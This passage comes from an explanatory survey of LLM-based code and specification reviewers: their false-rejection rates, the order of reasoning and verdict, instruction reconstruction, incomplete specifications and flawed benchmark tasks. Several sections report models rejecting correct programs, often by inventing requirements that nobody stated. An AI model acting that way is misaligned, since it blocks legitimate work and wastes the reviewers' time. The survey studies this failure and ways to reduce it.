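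The models often missed files whose role was clear only from other files. One requirement in the health system concerned a screen that shows a lab technician's name. The lab record stores only an ID number, so the screen depends on a file that looks up names and never mentions lab work. Rules that apply everywhere were even harder. A requirement that every waypoint have a longitude, latitude and altitude involved 76 of the drone system's 184 files. The cautious method found two of them, and the generous one found 28.

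These links are a poor basis for the fourth step. On the tourism system, the generous method produced 1,141 links for 116 files, about ten per file, so a file that serves no requirement would probably have a link anyway. The cautious method misses links, which would make necessary files look unrequested.

Mutants offer another way to find behaviour that no requirement controls. Shashank looks for mutants that behave differently from the original program without changing the verdict on any requirement. This works well for a function that a computer can run on a million inputs, but would be much harder for a whole application.

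### Correct work that reviewers reject

The third step depends on the reviewer's judgement, and the best-documented weakness in that judgement is that reviewers tend to reject correct work. Jin and Chen tested five models on more than 700 tasks from three public collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct and a buggy program. They asked the models for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs in the two larger collections.

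| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
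| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five models rejected more correct programs when they also had to give an explanation and a fix than when they gave only a verdict. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it made Mistral more lenient. On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for both an explanation and a fix cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

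Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that anyone could check. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had invented. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a short description can allow several behaviours and the "correct" program implements only one. These models are also old, and in Farrag's more recent test on short functions, with corrected labels, false rejections came to 3.7%.

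Jin and Chen's remedy uses the model's own fix to check its rejection. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions on the collection's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o generated from the specification. If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the filter approves the original. It also approves the original if only the fix fails. If only the original fails, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts.

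The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. It also let slightly more buggy programs through, with an increase of less than three percentage points in most cases. A reviewer in practice would probably gain less, because the filter relies on existing reference tests, and a team with tests that good would have less need of a reviewer.

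Models that review hardware designs make the same kind of error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models the specifications of 114 circuit designs, along with a correct and a buggy version of each, shown separately. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejections ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Together, the 12 models made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs. They made some of the false rejections because they misunderstood the rules of the hardware language, and others because they invented requirements about timing or style.

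Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models, and these were harder to catch than planted ones. On 42 designs that had both kinds, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 chances to catch a real bug and 9 of 504 for a planted one. Experiments that rely on planted faults, including Sion and April's, may therefore make reviewers look somewhat better than they are.

A model that rejects nearly everything will also catch most bugs, sometimes for the wrong reason. Mahmud used other models to check the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% identified the real defect. In one of the exceptions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but their explanations identified a legal piece of code as the defect and didn't mention the reset.

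### When the explanation comes

Mahmud also found that asking for reasoning improved some reviewers, which seems to contradict Jin and Chen. The main difference is that Jin and Chen's prompts have the model answer yes or no before it explains. A model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't change it. Mahmud varied the order and the amount of reasoning separately, on the three models that had gained most from reasoning first. The table shows the share of designs the models judged correctly.

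| What the model writes | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then a short reason | 69.7% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step analysis | 67.1% | 68.9% | 80.7% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 77.6% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Step-by-step analysis, then verdict | 86.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |

Even a short reason before the verdict helped, but longer reasoning after it made little difference. Gemma approved one circuit and then correctly explained why it was buggy. Mahmud found 15 responses with this kind of contradiction, and the verdict was correct in all 15 cases when the reason came first. GPT-4o also contradicted itself in Jin and Chen's experiment. In 93% of the 61 contradictory cases, it rejected a program that its explanation supported.

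The two results are therefore compatible, though Mahmud's experiment does not explain why asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict afterwards made it so much stricter. A model reads the whole prompt before answering, and a request to explain and repair faults may suggest that faults exist. Mahmud could not test this, because every prompt asked for a reason and told the model not to repair anything. Neither experiment had a model reason first, give a verdict and then propose a fix.

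Some weaker models missed more bugs when they reasoned before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its missed bugs rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, missed bugs rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. The strongest models changed little, probably because most already reason at length. Reasoning before the verdict is a sensible default, but a team using a weaker model should check both false rejections and missed bugs after making the change.

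### What a false rejection costs

A false-rejection rate that sounds modest can still mean that most rejections are wrong, because most work that reaches a reviewer is correct. Let π be the share of work that is faulty, *m* the share of faulty work that the reviewer misses, and *f* the share of correct work that it rejects. The share of rejections that are right is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

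Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. If reviewers made errors at the rates Mahmud measured, the results would be:

| Reviewer | Missed bugs | False rejections | Faulty changes caught | Correct changes rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 48 | 17 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 50 | 125 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 48 | 275 | 15% |
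| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 49 | 558 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 8.8% | 19.3% | 46 | 183 | 20% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash misses no faults, but about seven in ten of its rejections are mistaken. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to dismiss each mistaken rejection, the team spends 42 hours on them to catch 50 faults. That time is well spent on a chip that costs millions to manufacture again, but probably not on the wording of a web page. Mistaken rejections can do more harm when a coding agent acts on them without a person checking, because it may break correct code while trying to fix it.

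Checking one requirement at a time can multiply the problem. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 3.7% of correct items and a program has ten requirements, the chance that a correct program passes all ten is

$$(1-0.037)^{10} \approx 0.69,$$

so about three correct programs in ten would receive at least one false rejection. With 50 requirements it would be more than eight in ten. This assumes that the errors are independent, and a narrow question may also be easier to answer than a broad one. Jin and Chen and Mahmud asked for one verdict on each whole program or design, so their results don't show how splitting the specification affects the error rate.

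A team can reduce the harm from mistaken rejections by requiring more evidence for a rejection than for an approval. Jin and Chen suggest that the reviewer cite the exact clause and give an input that exposes the violation. Someone can then run that input, as with Ana's retry on Tuesday afternoon. If the reviewer can't produce such an input, the team can send the finding to the author as a question without blocking the release.

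### What falls between the requirements

A reviewer who checks requirements one at a time can miss a conflict between them. In one of Shashank's tasks, the program had to keep retrying a payment until it succeeded and to stop after three attempts. These rules conflict only when the first three attempts fail, so a reviewer who tests each rule with one or two failures will find both satisfied. Three models wrote this program. Each version stopped after three attempts, and all its tests passed.

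A checklist can even hide that no work could satisfy every item on it. Shashank asked for a product-launch email with a greeting, three sentences about features, a sentence about the benefit of each, and a body of fewer than seven sentences. That makes seven sentences if the greeting counts toward the body. A model judge with a checklist passed all 33 items across three emails and called the request satisfiable. It had left the greeting out of the count, which is a fair reading, but it did not report that every email would fail if the greeting were counted.

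The verdict on one requirement can also depend on an ambiguity in another. A gift card in the same study had a limit of $500 and a $5 bonus for large loads. It was unclear whether the bonus counted towards the limit, and a model marked the limit as ambiguous. The answer also affected the requirement for which loads the program should accept, but nobody had marked that requirement as ambiguous. Shashank's system therefore certified three programs that broke it.

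Reviewers can check requirements in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten requirements make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a hundred make 4,950 pairs. It is more practical to combine only requirements that use the same data, as A and B do, and to try values near their limits. Shashank's system searches for conflicts among formal versions of the requirements, and it found nine of ten planted conflicts before any code existed. However, it also produces a long list of questions for the customer. When it checked each of a checkout function's nine requirements against each of three implementations, it certified only 9 of the 27 cases and left the rest open.

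Properties of the whole system need a separate pass because no single function is responsible for them. For statement C, the reviewer would look for any sequence of requests that produces two charges, whichever parts of the code it passes through. An unwritten requirement has no row in the table, but unexplained code is sometimes evidence of one. For instance, the line that cuts retry keys to 32 characters may reflect a limit at the payment company that the specification should have mentioned.

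## Checking code by reconstructing the instruction it answers

A reviewer who has just read the requirements may see them in the code even when they are missing. Someone who knows that retry keys should survive a new login could glance at a variable called `customer_key` and assume that they do. Dividing the review between two models can avoid this. The first reads only the code and writes down what the programmer was probably asked to do. The second compares that text with the real specification, without seeing the code. A requirement missing from the reconstruction may also be missing from the program, and anything extra may be a feature that nobody requested.

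The first model does artifact-only review, so only the second can determine what the customer wanted. Google's workflow applies the same idea to design documents by having a goldfish explain the design back to the elephant.

### Two descriptions of the payment service

Take the faulty version of Ana's payment service, without its comments and docstring, which the first model might otherwise copy. Suppose the first model writes:

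> Charge the card and save the result under the login session and retry key. If a request repeats a key within the same session, return the saved result without charging again.

The second model finds "within the same session" in this text and "across login sessions" in the specification, and reports a conflict. The comparison requires no knowledge of payments.

Now suppose the first model writes:

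> Process a payment, using a retry key to prevent duplicate charges.

This is a fair summary of the faulty program, but it fits the repaired program equally well, so the second model finds no conflict and Ana pays twice. If the second model flagged the summary for not mentioning sessions, it would also flag an equally short summary of correct code.

### Choosing among programs

Researchers first used the idea to choose among programs. If a model writes 25 programs for one instruction, some may be right, and something has to pick one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation*, scored each program *y* against the instruction *x* in both directions:

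$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x \mid y)$$

The first term, called the Coder, measures the probability the model assigns to the program given the instruction. The second, the Reviewer, measures the probability it assigns to the instruction given the program. For the Reviewer term, the model scores each word of the real instruction instead of writing a reconstruction.

The Coder term alone favours very short programs, including some that do nothing. Adding the Reviewer term improved accuracy in 43 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 17 percentage points. But the Reviewer term can score a program too highly when it contains only a comment repeating the instruction, so Zhang and colleagues removed comments before scoring.

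Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, give an example in which the combined score fails. The task was to find the product of the first even and first odd numbers in a list. The combined score chose a program that multiplies any two numbers it receives. Subtracting the Coder score from the total gives the Reviewer score:

| Program | Coder | Reviewer | Total |
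|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two given numbers (wrong) | −23.06 | −46.87 | −69.93 |
| Finds the first even and first odd numbers in the list (right) | −36.67 | −36.18 | −72.85 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The Reviewer scored the correct program almost 11 points higher than the simpler one, but the Coder scored the simpler one almost 14 points higher.

Cao and colleagues' own method has the model write out an instruction for each candidate program. For the wrong program it wrote "Return the product of two numbers, one even and one odd." Beside the real instruction, this text plainly lacks the list and the word "first". The method then compares the programs in pairs. If *x*ᵢ is the instruction written from program *y*ᵢ, and *L*(*x*, *y*) is log *p*(*y* | *x*), program *i* beats program *j* when

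$$\big[L(x, y_i) - L(x_j, y_i)\big] - \big[L(x, y_j) - L(x_i, y_j)\big] > 0.$$

The first bracket is large if the real instruction points to program *i* more strongly than the rival program's instruction does. The correct program won all nine of its comparisons, and the incorrect one won four. The method was the most accurate in 10 of the 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four fairly small models.

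Both methods rank programs but don't show whether the best one is good enough. If every program stores retry keys by session, the top-ranked one will too.

### There and back again

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted to grade models without paying people to write problems. A model describes a piece of code *c* in at most 128 characters, then writes new code from the description alone and whatever surrounds the gap in the file. With *D* for describing and *G* for generating code, the score is

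$$\text{RTC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D(c)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim G(d)}\big[\text{sim}(c', c)\big]\Big],$$

where sim is 1 if the new code passes the original's tests and 0 otherwise. In other words, it is the share of round trips that preserve the tested behaviour.

Some code is easy to guess from its surroundings, so they also ran the second step with an uninformative note in place of the description. The difference between the two scores is the *lift*. On HumanEval, an early Gemini Pro model completed 34.8% of round trips with a lift of 19.6 points, so it got about 15% right without the description. Across seven models, the round-trip score correlated at 0.96 with the usual measure of coding ability.

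But a round trip is a poor check on the code itself. A faulty program passes if the model describes the fault and then rebuilds it, and a correct one fails if the description leaves out something important. Allamanis and colleagues often saw such omissions. For example, one description of code that discards old entries from a window of recent items left out the condition that the window must be full.

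IdentityChain, which Min, Ding and colleagues presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2023), starts one step earlier, with a human-written instruction. According to *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024), it generates a program from the instruction, summarises the program, generates a second program from the summary and compares the two programs. *InverseCoder* (2024) uses a similar test, which in the notation above is

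$$\mathbf{1}\big[\,G(D(G(x))) = G(x)\,\big],$$

with a value of 1 if both programs behave alike. A model can pass by making the same mistake twice. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the summary with the original instruction *x*.

### Clover's six checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) makes six comparisons, including that one. (This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who studied test reviews on GitHub.) Clover takes a program, its docstring and its *formal annotations*, which are logical statements of what must be true before and after the program runs. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations require that the list is not empty, that the result is in the list and that no number in it is larger than the result.

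| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations | A verifier proves that the code satisfies the annotations |
| Annotations | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and a program compares outputs |
| Docstring | Annotations | GPT-4 writes new annotations, and a verifier proves that they are equivalent |
| Annotations | Docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and, in a separate call, compares it with the original |
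| Docstring | Code | GPT-4 writes new code, and a program compares outputs |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4 writes a new docstring and, in a separate call, compares it with the original |

The last row is instruction reconstruction. Clover accepts a program only if it passes all six checks. On a set of textbook exercises, it accepted 87% of the correct programs and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. It also found six incorrect programs in an existing human-written collection.

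These results show little about how well reconstruction works alone. Sun and colleagues attribute the lack of false acceptances in large part to the formal checks and the comparison of outputs. The docstring check is also lenient, because GPT-4 gets three attempts and only one has to match. Clover assumes that the docstring and the annotations each determine the right result for every input, but Ana's specification, like most, doesn't determine the result for every input.

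### Faults that disappear in the description

The comparison works only if the description changes when the program's behaviour does. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* by having a model explain a program in plain English before and after a small planted change. People then judged whether the two explanations revealed the change. On 150 altered versions of human-written programs, GPT-4's explanations revealed it 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2's 85.3%.

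This is a big improvement, and current models may do better still. But these programs were small, and GPT-4 did worse on larger ones. On a separate set of synthetic programs, its rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for systems that run several tasks at once. The judges also had an easier job than a reviewer would, because they knew what had changed and could compare two explanations by the same model.

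Khatib and colleagues describe two kinds of miss. In one, the explanation is too vague, like the second description of Ana's service. For example, a function stopped returning its result, but neither explanation mentioned a return value. In the other, the explanation describes what the code was meant to do. After a change made a function return the last element of a heap instead of the first, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest element.

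Misses of the second kind are harder to prevent because the model recognises a familiar task and describes the code as if the programmer had done it properly. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tried to use this tendency to fix bugs. Eight models summarised faulty functions, then wrote a new version of each function from its summary and name. When the request for a summary was neutral, the new function was correct for 26% to 45% of the bugs, depending on the model. In most of those cases the summary had presumably left out the fault, though a model may sometimes have corrected a fault that the summary mentioned.

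In a study by Zhao and colleagues, two people read 636 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus had written from 318 buggy Java methods. They recorded whether each description kept the bug or stated the correct behaviour.

| Description | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the bug | 48 (15.1%) | 66 (20.8%) |
| Stated the right behaviour | 198 (62.3%) | 151 (47.5%) |
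| Did neither | 72 (22.6%) | 101 (31.8%) |

Overall, 18% of the descriptions kept the bug and 55% stated the right behaviour. Stating the right behaviour helps a test writer, since tests should expect it, and descriptions that did so accounted for 135 of the 186 bugs that the resulting tests caught. But it defeats a comparison with the specification, because the description matches the requirement only after the model has corrected the bug, and the faulty program passes.

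One of these methods inserts a tooltip's text into a web page without first converting characters that have a special meaning in HTML, which can let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. According to one description, the method makes the text safe. If the specification requires safe text, a model comparing it with that description would find no mismatch.

The figures exaggerate the problem for a careful reviewer, because Zhao and colleagues asked these models to describe a corrected method. A model told to report only what the code does should keep more of the bugs in its description. But many faults also disappeared when Twist and Zhang worded their request neutrally, and explicitly asking for the expected functionality made almost no difference (an average of 38% of bugs were repaired either way). Models asked for a plain summary may already tend to describe what the code is meant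 to do.

### Which defects show up

A description of code is unlikely to accidentally correct an error as large as a missing or added feature. If the payment service has no code for refunds, its description probably won't include them, and the comparison with the original instruction will show the gap. If the service emails a receipt that nobody requested, a reasonably full description will include the email. Reconstruction is therefore a useful complement to checking one requirement at a time, because it can find unrequested behaviour without a list of links between requirements and files. However, none of these experiments measured how often it finds added features.

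The method may also suit programs whose author misread the task. When Twist and Zhang had models repair their own failed programs, at most 11% of the repairs worked, with or without a summary. They think such failures often reflect a deeper misunderstanding of the task. If a program solves the wrong problem cleanly, a reader has no errors to correct when describing it, so the description may state the wrong problem accurately, as it did for the program that multiplied two numbers. But nobody checked Twist and Zhang's summaries against the original tasks, and many repairs may have failed because the model made new mistakes.

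Reconstruction can miss wrong boundary values and other small slips. The repaired payment service accepts purchases made today or yesterday, and a model would naturally describe this as "refuses requests more than one day late", which is almost word for word what the specification requires. That description omits the fifteen hours in which Ana can still pay twice, so comparing it with the specification can't reveal the error. A description could just as easily omit the line that cuts retry keys to 32 characters.

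More detailed instructions should help. The first model could list every condition, limit and stored value, and state exactly when two requests count as the same. But this would bring the list closer to the code, and at the extreme the second model would be doing an ordinary code review in English. Detail can also obscure the code's purpose. Allamanis and colleagues saw descriptions that listed low-level operations but missed the logic behind them.

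### Mistakes in the comparison

Even with a good description, the second model has to decide which differences matter. If it treats "prevents duplicate charges" as equivalent to the rule about login sessions, it approves the fault. If it treats every omission as a violation, it rejects correct work. On the buggy methods that Zhao and colleagues studied, a model that reported only outright conflicts could have caught at most the 18% of bugs that carried over into the descriptions. Reporting omissions as well would raise that maximum to 45%, but would also cause false alarms about every detail that a description of correct code left out.

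Such alarms could be common. Cao and colleagues checked 400 reconstructed instructions against the code they described. They judged 70.3% correct, 24.0% partly correct and 5.8% wrong, and the most common problem was missing detail. If those rates held for correct programs, a strict comparison could flag about three in ten of them solely because of flaws in the reconstructed instruction.

A mismatch can therefore come from the program or from its description, and the second model needs the code to determine which. *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a system that extracts written records of reusable skills from code. One model rebuilds the code from the record without seeing the original, and a judge that can see the original compares it with the rebuilt version. If they differ too much, another model decides whether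 the record was wrong or the rebuilding failed.

The explanation for a mismatch also needs checking. When the models in Jin and Chen's experiment rejected a buggy program, they described the symptoms correctly at least 91% of the time, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. A programmer who trusts the stated cause may fix the wrong thing.

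For both reasons, it is better to treat a difference between the texts as a reason to check the code than as proof of a defect. For Ana's service, a reviewer with the specification would look in the code for the source of the phrase "within the same session", find `session.id` in the lookup, and run the payment again after a second login.

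## What a reviewer cannot catch when the specification is incomplete

Reviewers use tests, requirement tables and reconstructed instructions to compare the program with the specification. These methods can't show whether the program is right when that depends on a fact missing from both.

Sion and April's specification, for example, deliberately doesn't settle whether an empty retry key is valid. Suppose Ana's payment service has the same gap and two shops want to use it. Many of the first shop's customers have an old version of the app that always sends an empty key, so the shop needs the server to accept their payments. The second shop thinks payments without a key are too risky, because the server can't recognise a repeat, so it needs the server to refuse them. The program accepts empty keys, which meets the first shop's need but not the second's.

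### Why a better reviewer doesn't help

A reviewer who has only the specification S and the program P has exactly the same material for both shops. Let *q* be the chance that this reviewer rejects the program, allowing for any randomness in a model's answers. It must be the same in both cases. For the first shop a rejection is a false rejection, and for the second an approval is a missed defect, so

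$$\Pr[\text{false rejection, shop 1}] + \Pr[\text{missed defect, shop 2}] = q + (1-q) = 1.$$

A reviewer can move the error from one shop to the other, but the total stays at one, even with a stronger model, more time or a panel of ten reviewers. Only evidence that differs between the shops, such as the drafting conversation or an answer from the owner, can lower the total.

Reviewers' general knowledge helps on average. If nine shops in ten refuse empty keys, a reviewer who rejects a program for accepting them will be right nine times in ten. But the author probably has the same knowledge and will usually have programmed what most shops want. The remaining faults will then tend to be in programs for unusual shops, and a reviewer relying on common sense will approve them. This is likely to be worst when the reviewer is a fresh instance of the model that wrote the program.

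### A ceiling on recall

Suppose each faulty program has one defect, and for a share *u* of them the deciding fact is unwritten. Let *g* be the average chance that the reviewer rejects those programs anyway. Even if the reviewer catches every other defect,

$$\text{recall} \le (1-u) + u\,g.$$

A reviewer who reports only violations of written rules has a *g* of zero, so their catch rate can't exceed 1 − *u*. Guessing raises both *g* and this limit. But *g* is also the chance that the reviewer rejects the same programs when their owners want them as they are.

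This limit applies only to omitted facts that leave no trace in the documents. Farrag's reviewers, who saw only the documents, found 62.4% of the omitted decisions because many of the designs contained a clue that something was missing.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. Sixty of the faulty programs break a written rule. The other 40 handle something the specification left open in a way the owner did not want. Of the 900 correct programs, 360 also handle something the specification left open, but happen to do it the way the owner wanted. The reviewer makes no mistakes about written rules. Relying on common sense for the rest, it objects to 30 of the 40 faulty programs that break no written rule and 90 of the 360 correct ones.

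| What the reviewer does about open choices | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves them all | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects those that look odd | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Rejects them all | 100 | 360 | 22% |

Haeri and Ghelichi measured a steeper version of this trade. They had models reimplement functions from Python's standard library, so the library itself decided what was correct. One such function, `zfill`, pads a number with zeros, and a tester who hasn't read the rules has to guess whether "-42" becomes "-0042" or "00-42". (Python gives the first.)

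Testers with the written rules caught every faulty program and rejected no correct ones. Testers without the rules who were told to cover edge cases caught 83% of the faulty programs but rejected 68% of the correct ones. A third group, told to exercise as many paths through the program as possible, rejected no correct programs but caught only 37% of the faulty ones, because its tests rarely checked what should happen in error cases.

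### How much goes unwritten

The share *u* is hard to measure because nobody keeps a list of unwritten facts, but some evidence suggests that gaps are common. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions between people and coding agents. In 56% of them, the opening instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project itself.

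Their main example is close to Ana's double charge. Payments in an online shop often time out, so a user tells the agent to add a module that retries them. According to the shop's logs, most payments that timed out had gone through, and only the reply was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. A reviewer with only the instruction and the new module might suspect this, but one with the logs could confirm it.

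So how many missing requirements a reviewer can catch depends partly on what counts as the artifact. A reviewer who can read the whole project has access to perhaps half of them, by Liu and colleagues' count, and the rest would have to come from a person.

### Tests that pass but check too little

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how gaps in a specification affect tests written without seeing the code being tested. Their benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, pairs 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects with the developers' own tests for them. Each requirement is a short scenario in structured English, with a starting situation, an action and an expected outcome. The LLM agent writing the test gets this scenario, the names of the functions the test should call and much of the surrounding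 project, but not the code that implements the required behaviour or the developers' tests.

Qi and colleagues ran eight combinations of agent and model on 2,051 of the requirements, after setting aside near-duplicates. Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced passing tests for 82.8% of the requirements, more than any other combination, but its tests were behaviourally adequate for only 33.8%. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 had the highest adequacy rate, at 35.9%.

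Qi and colleagues measured adequacy by making mutants of the code that the developers' test runs and recording which ones made that test fail, an average of about 121 per requirement. An agent's test is adequate if it passes on the real program and catches all of those mutants. This standard is strict. The average passing test from Codex CLI with DeepSeek caught 91% of the mutants, and lowering the threshold to 95% would raise that agent's adequacy rate from 33.8% to 53.9%.

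Under this measure, the developers' choice of what to check counts as correct. In 25 scenarios from one project, the requirement names a few fields of a server's response, but the developers' test compares the whole response. A tester who checks only the named fields follows the requirement, but only 9 of the 320 passing tests for these scenarios counted as adequate. In another case, the developers loaded a prepared document from a file, while the agent built an equivalent object in its test. The agent's test passed but caught only 10 of 110 mutants. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a test may satisfy a defensible reading of the text.

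The 33.8% therefore includes both careless testing and reasonable differences of interpretation, and both seem to matter. Of the inadequate tests from Codex CLI with DeepSeek, 78% still passed after running at least one mutated line that the developers' test would have caught. A different route through the program can't fully explain those cases.

Qi and colleagues examined 200 passing tests that fell short to find out why, using a model for part of the classification. Depending on the agent, 90% to 99% of these tests fell short where the requirement left the setup ambiguous or part of the expected outcome unstated. GPT-6 Sol cost 30 times as much per test as the smaller GPT-6 Luna, but its adequacy rate was only three points higher.

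In 120 of the 200 cases, however, the missing information was in the agent's workspace, for instance in a prepared data file, so the agent could in principle have found it. In most of the other 80, the missing convention appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed, so the agent could only guess.

### How benchmark builders handle the gap

Incomplete specifications also make coding benchmarks fail good programs when a hidden test depends on an unwritten choice. SWE-bench grades an agent's fix with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In one task, the bug report says that a function ignores its `copy` option, but the hidden test also requires a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees.

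The example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The screening was deliberately strict, since a severe rating from any one of three developers excluded a task.

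The screening of tasks for SWE-bench Verified still missed many flawed ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a new function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the flawed tasks in this sample alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

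Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that the parameter came from its memory of the project's release notes. The model had evidence from outside the description, which is consistent with the argument about the two shops. A reviewer that seems good at guessing unwritten requirements on well-known public software may therefore do much worse on a company's private code.

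OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In this audit, investigating agents could read the project, which helped them distinguish ambiguities that nearby code resolves from requirements that nobody could have worked out.

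*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that asks agents to build 186 complete programs from written specifications. The researchers tried to remove gaps in the specifications before publishing. One reviewing model compares each specification with the hidden tests and flags any test that depends on a choice the specification leaves open. This model isn't given the reference program, so it can't fill such gaps from the program's behaviour. A second model compares the tests with the reference program, without the specification. For each open choice, the researchers either write it into the specification or relax the test to accept any reasonable behaviour.

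Agents then attempt the tasks, and another reviewer decides whether each failure was the fault of the program or the task. After all the repairs, a model judge still attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 of 744 attempts (3.9%). This rate is low for programs of this size, though the judge could also miss flaws.

Ding and colleagues wrote the tests before the specification, so they could settle any open question by checking what the tests required or by changing the tests. Most teams lack this advantage. Whoever reviews Ana's payment service has no tests that settle such questions and has to ask the shop.

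### A verdict of "undetermined"

A reviewer that can give a third verdict no longer has to be wrong about one of the two shops. It can report that the specification doesn't cover empty retry keys, that the program accepts them, and that the owner should say whether this is right.

In the example with 1,000 programs, a reviewer who asked the owner about every open choice would ask 400 questions to find 40 faults. At five minutes per answer, the owner would spend 33 hours, or 50 minutes per fault. Fifty minutes is worth spending to find a double charge but not to find a badly worded error message, so the reviewer should first ask the questions whose answers could reveal the most harmful faults.

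A reviewer could also avoid all errors by calling everything undetermined. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by scoring questions like defect reports. Recall is the share of gaps found, and precision is the share of questions that address a real gap. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its F1 is only 14.5%.

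Noticing the gap is the harder problem. Sion and April's specification-first reviewers raised at least one question in 91.1% of runs, but the paper mentions questions about only two of the five deliberate gaps. A reviewer who misses a gap will treat the specification as complete and confidently return a verdict of "satisfied".

### Whether models notice what is missing

Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 tasks and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Four leading models of early 2026 found between 23.5% and 36.2% of the gaps on software tasks. On database queries, they found between 14.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) and 61.2% (Claude Opus 4.6). Newer models may do better. Trinh and colleagues also found that training a smaller model to ask improved both its questions and its results.

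One of the paper's side experiments suggests that reading the specification alone misses most gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. For example, a reader may not notice that a request to count "quick pit stops" leaves "quick" undefined until they have to write the query. Detection of contradictions fell least, probably because both conflicting statements were often in the text.

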